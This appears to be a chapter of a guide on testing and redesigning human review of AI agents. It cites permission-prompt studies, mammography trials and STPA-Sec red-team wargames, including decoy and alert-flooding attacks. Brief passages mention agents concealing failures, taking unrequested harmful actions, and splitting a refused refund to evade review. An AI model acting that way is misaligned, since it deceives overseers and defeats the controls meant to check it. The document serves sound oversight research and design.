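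To learn whether the AI's output caused reviewers to miss errors, an organisation needs to compare their detection rate with that of a second group who judge the same items without seeing the output. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) sets out a trial with such a control group, in which security analysts sort suspicious emails. The trial scores the analysts separately on emails that the AI agent judged correctly, malicious emails that it missed and harmless ones that it flagged. The design includes a pessimistic case, which assumes that 20% of emails are malicious, compared with 11.82% in the paper's own collection. It also assumes that the agent finds only 80% of the malicious emails and that only 80% of the emails it flags are malicious.

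Because the seeded errors are a sample, the result needs an interval. If reviewers catch a share p of n seeded errors, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, their measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre one. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 246 seeded errors. A company that reviews 100 items an hour and seeds one item in 200 would need about three weeks of round-the-clock review to collect that many.

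The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If reviewers catch all 20 errors, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, although a team that misses nearly 14% of such errors would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, works better there. Both methods assume that the results are independent. Ten results from one reviewer carry less information about a team than one result from each of ten reviewers, so the test should include as many reviewers as possible.

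### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

In 2026, Anthropic ran a seeded-error test to find out how well users screen permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask for approval before actions such as running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) describes the study. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the test. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval never ran anything dangerous.

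The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with an interval from about 11.5% to 15.7%. An automated classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits the prediction by Amazon's Eric Brandwine that people who approve an agent's actions start well and get steadily worse, except that these testers did not start well. It is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The results therefore compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in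 each group, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 5%.

Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company infers from this that many click through by reflex. The approval rate cannot establish that, for the reasons above. Comparing it with how users respond to plans is more informative. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas most prompts concern routine commands that they have no reason to refuse. The 97% figure also excludes the many actions that users have chosen not to review. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

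Anthropic used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in flagged sessions that used the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

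The main result should be treated with caution, in part because Anthropic sells the product that contains the alternative and benefits when agents run longer without stopping. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read a command more carefully than someone hired to work in a test environment, where approving a deletion has no real consequences. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was.

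The study also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so it does not show whether they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. The field data allow a rough guess. If testers refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as users do, they were more than four times as likely overall to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, so they were reading at least some of the prompts. After 50 prompts, their refusal rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for safe ones, close to the equal rates that random clicking would produce.

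### Independent results

A smaller experiment found much better detection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the actions that the task required.

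Some of the unrequested actions were arguably welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions, and only seven allowed the assistant to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences could explain the gap between Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 14%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were errors, compared with one prompt in a whole session in Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding. The two studies cannot show which difference matters most. But if an organisation's reviewers approve commands between other tasks and rarely see a dangerous one, their conditions are closer to those in Anthropic's study.

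In Yan's study, fewer prompts did not lead to closer scrutiny, at least in a session this short, so seeing too many prompts may not be the only reason people approve too much. Another group set rules in advance about which kinds of action needed their permission, and so received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group.

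Surveys support Anthropic's account of users approving actions without looking, but they cannot confirm its detection rate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, so care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions. This gap resembles the one between plans and prompts in Anthropic's data. The developers did distinguish between actions, since 36% often approved access to the internet or outside tools without close review, but only 21% did so for access to passwords or other sensitive files.

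Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were not more careful. Of those who knew of at least one, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge or understate their own habits.

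### From detection rate to remaining risk

An organisation can convert a detection rate into the number of dangerous actions that get past its reviewers:

undetected dangerous actions = actions × share that are dangerous × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a reviewer must approve each one, and 10 of them (0.1%) are dangerous. If reviewers detect 13.6% of the dangerous actions, they stop an average of 1.4 a day and let 8.6 through, or more than 3,100 a year.

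| Test | How common the errors were | Detection rate | Undetected per day, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden errors | One task in three | 39% | 6.1 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% | 4.0 |

The lower rows probably understate how many dangerous actions reviewers would miss, because errors in those tests were hundreds of times more common than this agent's one in a thousand. Even at Yan's detection rate, four dangerous actions a day get through. That may be tolerable if each one is a refund to the wrong customer, but not if it is the loss of a database, so an organisation should calculate this separately for each type of harm.

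False alarms need to be counted too. With Yan's false alarm rate of 5.9%, reviewers would stop about 589 acceptable actions a day to catch 6 dangerous ones. Someone would then have to deal with the stopped actions, 99% of which would be harmless, and would face the same problem of habituation as the first reviewers.

The least certain number in the formula is usually the share of actions that are dangerous, which a seeded-error test does not measure. Measuring it directly is slow because an expert would have to examine 3,000 randomly chosen actions to find about three dangerous ones. The detection rate gives a faster estimate. If reviewers who catch 13.6% of seeded errors stop 10 dangerous actions in a week, there were probably about 74 in total, and 64 went through. This estimate holds only if the real errors are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones. If they are harder, even more got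 through.

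## Redesigning human review

An organisation whose reviewers miss most errors can try to improve the review process before replacing it. Reviewers did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, so the conditions of review may matter a great deal. Automated replacements also miss things, and Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot test an agent against every sequence of actions it might take. Some errors will therefore appear only in use, and it may take a person to recognise them.

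The best evidence that human review can be repaired comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists working without it, and did 44% fewer readings (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that using AI agents wears down the attention and skill people need to supervise them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Among many remedies, they want the companies that build agents to make users think at important moments, for example by recording their own view before they see a recommendation. They want the organisations that use agents to schedule breaks, keep people's skills in practice and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving. Their position paper reports no experiments,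 and it recommends combining these measures rather than ranking them. But it is practical to decide first what to review, because most ways of improving people's judgment take more time per item, and reviewing fewer items frees that time.

### Choosing what to review

Reviewing an agent's plan replaces many small approvals with one that a person can think about, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. But the agent may not keep to its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. An agent may propose a sensible plan to delete inactive accounts, then run a command that also deletes active ones. The software therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and ask the person again if they differ.

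Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing in batches. The agent finishes a unit of work, such as all the changes needed to fix one bug, and a person then reviews them together. This makes related changes easier to judge, but it suits only work that someone can still undo.

Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, need their own approval even when they were part of an approved plan. This adds some delay, and someone has to keep the list of these actions short, because approval becomes routine again if half of an agent's actions are on it.

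Reviewers can also concentrate on cases that the AI is likely to get wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. They also liked checking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but that is a poor reason to choose them. The workshops recorded how people experienced the work and did not establish which approach catches the most errors. Sending reviewers the cases the AI is unsure about also misses any errors it makes with confidence.

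### Why some items should be chosen at random

Any rule for choosing which items to review will miss some errors, and reviewers who see only the selected items cannot discover them. The simplest way to find out what the rule misses is to also review a random sample of the remaining items.

Human reviewers can miss many cases when an AI selects what they read. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the scores that an AI model gave to mammograms of women with breast cancer. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists who read only the top-scoring mammograms would not have looked at the mammograms for the other 55% of interval cancers. Some of these cancers were probably not yet visible, so radiologists would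 not have caught them all even by reading every mammogram.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day. A rule sends 500 of them to reviewers, who find 40 errors. The company also checks 300 actions chosen at random from the other 9,500 and finds 3 errors, or 1%. That suggests about 95 errors a day among the actions that the rule passed over, so the rule picked up only 40 of about 135. The estimate is rough, because 3 errors in 300 are consistent with anything from about 20 to 275 a day. Even a sample without errors leaves some doubt:

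highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

If reviewers find no errors in 300 items, the true error rate could still be 1% (an approximate 95% upper limit). Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no errors. At 3 minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours, so a company might spread them over a week or more. The sample should go to the best reviewers, because any error they miss makes the estimate too low. They should not see the AI's risk score, because a "low risk" label can make reviewers less careful.

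*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical research, describes a failure that clinicians could not have seen case by case. Before anyone had independently evaluated it, hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have noticed this from the alerts they saw for each patient, because a missed case produced no alert.

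### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first may stop judging the case for themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and were shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the effect in practice may be smaller.

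One remedy is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues add that this leaves a record the organisation can analyse later. But forming a proper opinion takes about as long as doing the job, which uses up most of the time the AI saves. The method therefore suits high-stakes decisions and random samples better than routine work.

It also doesn't remove the bias. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people first estimated which of two answers was correct, then consulted an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that most participants would know little about them.

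In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could question the AI freely. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting its answer every time. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Those who read them did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling some participants about a possible bonus had no significant effect either.

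The second experiment gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each question looking for evidence online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. Those with the list averaged 73% correct and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers gave no more correct answers than they would have by accepting everything the AI said.

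Doing the research also made participants in both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have taken any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm.

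Everyone in these experiments gave an opinion first, so the results cannot show how much that step helps. The participants were also non-experts whose first opinions were little better than guesses. A specialist has more reason to stick to a first opinion when the AI disagrees.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

The lists in the second experiment may have failed partly because they were poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert's research. The same AI also wrote both the lists and the answers people were checking, so it may have overlooked the same things in both.

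Reviewers can more safely rely on material that the AI did not write, such as the original document, the raw log of an agent's actions or the result of a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI's explanations can be wrong and can make people trust it too much. They recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs, because agents sometimes conceal failures. Developers have to build links from each claim to its source, and reviewers need time to follow them. Software can take over checks that need no judgment, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the document.

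How much this helps probably depends on the task. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because its work on images is easier to check. He notes that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one.

### Rotation and practice without the system

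Moving reviewers between tasks and limiting their sessions should counter fatigue. This requires more trained people, and reviewers may lose information about what an agent has been doing at each handover. The evidence for rotation comes mainly from older studies of attention, such as Mackworth's clock experiments. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation with people who supervise AI agents.

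There is some direct evidence that skills fade without practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study did not test whether regular practice prevents the decline.

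When people practise without the system, the organisation loses whatever the AI would have saved in those hours, but it learns how well they perform alone, which it needs to know before relying on them to take over. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses gives up less of those savings but may not protect them from being misled. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who were not.

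### Adding a second reader

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed. If each has detection rate d and their mistakes are independent, then:

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)²

If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. Two who each catch 13.6% would catch only 25%, so adding a second reviewer to a very poor review still leaves most errors uncaught. It also raises the false alarm rate if either reviewer can stop an action, from 5.9% for each reviewer to about 11.5% for the pair. Real pairs will usually catch fewer errors than these figures suggest, because both people find the same cases difficult. The shortfall is larger if both have seen the same wrong answer from the AI.

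Breast screening programmes have long used second readers. In many, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This roughly doubles the work, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced radiologists. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

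AI can serve as an extra reader without influencing the others. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in the same article, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Hernström and colleagues cite a Swedish study that added AI to one radiologist's reading and a Hungarian study that added it to two radiologists' readings. In these studies, reading with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists found without it.

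### The Swedish mammography trial

Hernström and colleagues' own trial, MASAI, used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Two radiologists also read any examination the software failed to analyse.

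The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the AI's marks on suspicious areas were hidden until the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected that knowing how likely cancer was would help radiologists miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
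|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The 44% saving is in the number of readings, so the time saved may be different. Finding more cancers is also not enough to show a benefit, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the researchers' test that AI-supported reading should not be more than 20% worse, but it does not show that AI-supported reading was better, because chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). Lund University nevertheless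 promised "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

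The radiologists also corrected the AI. Their instructions were to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have meant 3,800 women instead of the 1,110 they did recall.

Several features of the trial may not carry over to other kinds of review. Biopsies and the cancer registry eventually showed which decisions were wrong, whereas a police force may never learn that an AI-written summary left out a witness. The 16 readers were specialists, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year. For each case, they looked at a standard set of images and decided whether to recall the woman, but someone supervising an agent may have to judge a database command and a contract in the same hour.

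At least one radiologist still read every scan in the trial, so it supports removing the second reader from low-risk cases, but not removing the only reader. Radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they kept practising without it. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every scan lose that practice. In the comparison of model versions, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one, so an organisation has to test its routing again whenever the model changes.

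### Whether people and AI do better together

Earlier research on people working with AI was less encouraging. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to hurt performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either when the people were better than the AI.

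These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because AI systems have changed so much. Even within the meta-analysis, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. Later trials suggest that the type of task matters. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI. But Sánchez describes a trial of open-ended diagnosis with 50 physicians, in which those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, an insignificant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

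MASAI shows that AI can help specialists, but an organisation that relies on oversight needs to know whether people improve on the AI. MASAI could not test this because it had no group in which AI decided alone. The diagnosis trial did have one, and physicians using the AI scored lower than the AI alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so if the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, fewer reviewers will be able to improve on them, except where the reviewers have knowledge the model lacks.

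### Signs that a redesigned review is still failing

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that an organisation can look for in its review records. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or no more time on complicated items than on simple ones. They may disagree with the AI less often as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The agent's reports may also become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire, which could happen if developers train the agent on users' approvals.

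Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Reviewers also get faster with experience, and they disagree less if the AI improves. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them may simply leave items open longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that employers could use the data to judge staff. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it, but says these measures still need testing.

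Missed seeded errors are more direct evidence, if the organisation has decided in advance what detection rate each kind of harm requires. If the random sample shows that unselected items contain errors about as often as selected ones, the routing rule is no better than chance. The organisation should also compare the final decisions with the AI's original outputs in cases where the right answer later becomes known. If review has not reduced serious errors, the organisation should not count it as protection against them.

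## Running a wargame of adverse outcomes

An organisation that cannot rely on reviewers to catch dangerous actions can look for those actions before it deploys the system. A reviewer may have a few seconds for each action and sees it in isolation. People planning a deployment can spend days considering which actions would be dangerous, including sequences such as a series of small refunds that add up to a large theft. They can also change the design, while a reviewer can usually only approve or refuse.

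One way to organise this search is a wargame, a structured exercise in which opposing teams make decisions in a scenario. A red team tries to cause harm, a blue team tries to prevent it, and an adjudicator judges what each move would have achieved. In a wargame of an AI system, the red team also plays careless users, bad luck and the system's own mistakes, since these can do as much harm as an attacker.

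Red teams that start from the technology can overlook the most harmful failures. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the red-teaming of generative AI, drawing on *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), earlier work from the same institution, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Red teams tend to attack the AI model rather than the whole system around it, and they pay too little attention to real-world harm. For example, a team may try to get a customer-service chatbot to swear without checking whether it could empty a customer's account.

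STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm instead. STPA is a method of finding hazards that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work. STPA-Sec follows the same steps and adds deliberate attacks to the causes that analysts consider. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that US Air Force testers used STPA before neural networks first flew an XQ-58A, a large military drone, in July 2023.

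### Working back from the harm

Suppose the company from the earlier examples plans to let AI agents pay refunds and change customers' account details. A reviewer must approve any refund above $500, and a supervisor who watches a dashboard can shut agents off.

The analysts begin by listing the possible losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, from a death to a damaged reputation. The company would probably think first of losing money. Customers would add losing access to their accounts or having strangers read their data, so someone has to represent them.

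The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For example, "the company pays money it does not owe" is a hazard, and a distracted reviewer is one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes, because analysts who start from one cause easily overlook others. A team that starts from the distracted reviewer will look for ways to keep reviewers alert. It would be more likely to notice that refunds of $500 or less never reach a reviewer if it started from the wrongly paid money.

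Reversing a hazard turns it into a requirement. Here, the requirement is that the company pays only what it owes. A second requirement is that if the company does pay money it does not owe, it finds out and limits the loss.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who and what controls the system. People and software that give orders go above whatever they control. Arrows point down for orders and up for the information that comes back. At the company, a manager who sets the refund limits is at the top, with the reviewer and the supervisor below, then the agents, then the payment system. The drawing includes the reviewer because reviewers also act on incomplete information and can make mistakes.

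Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a problem. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the information they need to give safe orders, and others who receive information but cannot act on it. For example, the company's reviewer may never learn which approved refunds were fraudulent, while the fraud department learns this but may have no way to stop an agent.

An arrow shows that someone can send an order, but the recipient may not obey it. Whoever leaves out an arrow is also assuming that the two parties can't communicate. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during the July 2026 hacking tests, so a drawing of its plan would have had no arrows between them. Analysts who questioned that assumption would have had to ask how the agents might communicate anyway.

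The analysts then ask how each order in the drawing could create a hazard. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sorts the possibilities under four headings, which the table applies to the company. An order may be missing, wrong, or mistimed, or it may end too soon or go on too long.

| Action | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Cut short or prolonged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing | A thief gets the money | The customer gets the money before returning the goods | The agent keeps paying a monthly credit after the customer has left |
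| Reviewer holds a refund | A fraudulent refund goes through | An honest customer has to wait | The hold comes after the bank transfer | The reviewer releases the money before the identity check is complete |
| Supervisor shuts off an agent | A faulty agent keeps running | The supervisor shuts off the wrong agent | The agents complete 133 actions first | The supervisor restarts the agent before anyone has fixed the fault |

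Actions that come at the wrong time or last too long may be especially hard to prevent when a person supervises a much faster machine, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Knight Capital's staff were too slow to stop the company's faulty trading system, and they also made the mistake of removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

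Finally, the analysts work out how each of these things could happen. A controller may give a harmful order because of false information, as the Therac-25 operator did when the screen indicated that her patient had received too little radiation. A controller may also give a safe order that has no effect. The company's reviewer might refuse a $900 refund, for example, and the agent, still trying to satisfy the customer, might pay it as two refunds of $450. Some losses involve no malfunction. If a customer asks for the same refund by e-mail and by phone, two agents may each handle the request correctly, and the company would pay twice.

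Analysts can do all this before the system exists. Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can start with only one controller, one order and one thing to control, then add detail as the design develops.

### Playing red against blue

Both teams work on the last of these steps, identifying the paths to harm. Blue lists the paths it expects and its defence against each one, while red writes its own list of paths. Blue should hand in its list before reading red's, because people who have seen an idea easily convince themselves that they had already thought of it. For each path, red should name the loss, the unsafe action that causes it and the events that lead to that action, so that an adjudicator has something definite to judge.

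Red should look for accidents and misuse as well as attacks. An agent might pay a refund twice because the payment system was slow to confirm the first payment. An employee might raise the refund limit on a friend's account. A thief might hide an instruction to the agent in a photograph of damaged goods. A weekly cap on refunds to any one account, which no employee can change alone, would limit the loss in all three cases. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so fixing a flaw may prevent both. But only an attacker will look for a way around the cap, so blue has to test its defences again against a red team that knows about them.

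Suppose red proposes to steal from the company through refunds of $490 each, which need no approval. Blue has no defence, so the theft succeeds. The company then requires approval for any refund that brings an account's monthly total above $500. In the next round, red spreads the refunds over 40 accounts that all pay into the same bank account, so blue has to add up refunds by bank account too. The analysis should also include the drawbacks of each fix. If the new rule sends reviewers another 60 refunds an hour, and each takes 3 minutes to review, the company needs about 4 more reviewers for them to be busy no more than 80% of the time.

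If a path succeeds, the design needs to change. If the adjudicator cannot decide whether a path would succeed, it needs a practical test on the real system. If a path fails, someone should still record what stopped it, because the ruling holds only while that defence works. The teams should replay the game when the system changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the AI model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company that upgrades its model but keeps last year's analysis cannot know whether it meets that requirement.

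### The SEI's drone exercise

Walsh and colleagues ran such a wargame on an imaginary system in which one person supervises a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. The operator tells an AI agent what they want, and the agent passes missions on to the drones. A flight control system steers each drone, and a computer vision model searches the drone's sensor data for people. The operator receives status reports and alerts.

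Blue knew how the system worked and drew a diagram of it. Red had only partial knowledge, so it reasoned that any such system would have to plan a mission, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, and recognise what to report. Blue's system did all of these things. Red then looked for attacks that would work on many possible designs and worked out what reconnaissance it would need to carry them out.

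The red and blue teams named the same four losses, but the blue team listed death and injury first, while the red team listed the loss of sensitive information first. They also identified mostly the same hazards, though only one team thought of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues describe three of the red team's attacks in detail, all intended to cause the same unsafe action, in which a drone raises no alert when an unidentified person is present.

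In one attack, intruders dressed as the base's own soldiers, whom the system had to ignore. The attack failed because Blue had planned to identify its soldiers with AprilTags, printed square codes that a camera can read. The attack might do better in a second round, since an intruder could photograph a tag and print a copy.

In another, the intruders wear adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to make a vision model overlook whatever carries them. Blue had considered training the model on such patterns and processing the images to weaken their effect. The ruling was that only practical red-teaming could settle whether the patches would work. That depends on the particular model and on conditions such as distance and light, which players cannot judge by discussion.

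The attack that succeeded used decoys. The drones automatically leave their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so red proposed creating ambiguous signals away from the real intruders. Blue had no defence. This attack can work without any malfunction in the system, and testing the vision model by itself would not reveal it. A human in the loop might not help either, because each diversion would look like a sensible response to something suspicious. A second drone could be sent to cover the gap, but red also suggested triggering investigations by two drones at once, which might defeat that fix.

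Red also suggested overwhelming the operator with alerts from across the swarm, which might not take many extra alerts. Suppose 12 drones each raise 2 alerts an hour, and each alert takes the operator 90 seconds. That is 36 minutes of work an hour. If intruders can double the number of alerts, the operator has 72 minutes of work every hour, and the alert about the real intruders may be waiting in the queue.

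Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them. On paper, 3 attacks succeeded, 7 partly succeeded and 11 failed. Walsh and colleagues do not say how many of the successful attacks blue had missed, so we cannot tell from the figures how much anticipating an attack helps.

They conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate attacks. The blue team anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks (48%), but with so few attacks the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 69%. They report no comparison with teams that worked without the method, so an ordinary analysis might have done as well. The decoy attack is a stronger reason to use STPA-Sec. The red team found a serious weakness outside the AI model without knowing how the system worked, and the blue team could fix it before anyone built a drone.

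### Who plays red and how much they know

The people who built a system know it best, but they share the assumptions behind it and may not want to find serious faults, so a good red team also needs outsiders. For the refund company, these might include a fraud investigator, someone who handles customer complaints, and a reviewer who knows which checks colleagues skip when they are busy.

Red also needs protection from whoever wants the system deployed. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes rules for red teams that examine a company's AI strategy, and most of them suit a wargame equally well. An independent committee commissions the work, and the people who own the strategy cannot narrow its scope. Managers may correct factual errors in the findings but may not soften or delete them. The red team has no financial interest in the project going ahead. If someone refuses the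 team a document, the refusal goes into the report. Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the approach in practice and that it takes too many resources for routine, low-risk automation.

The organisers also have to decide how much to tell the red team. A team with little information imitates an outside attacker and shows what that attacker would need to find out first. But it may waste time on attacks that the design already rules out, and it will miss weaknesses that only an insider could see. A team with full information finds more of these weaknesses. The red team can play first with public information and then again with the complete design. Attacks that the team finds only in the second round depend on inside knowledge, which an employee may already have and an outsider may eventually obtain.

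### Judging what a move would achieve

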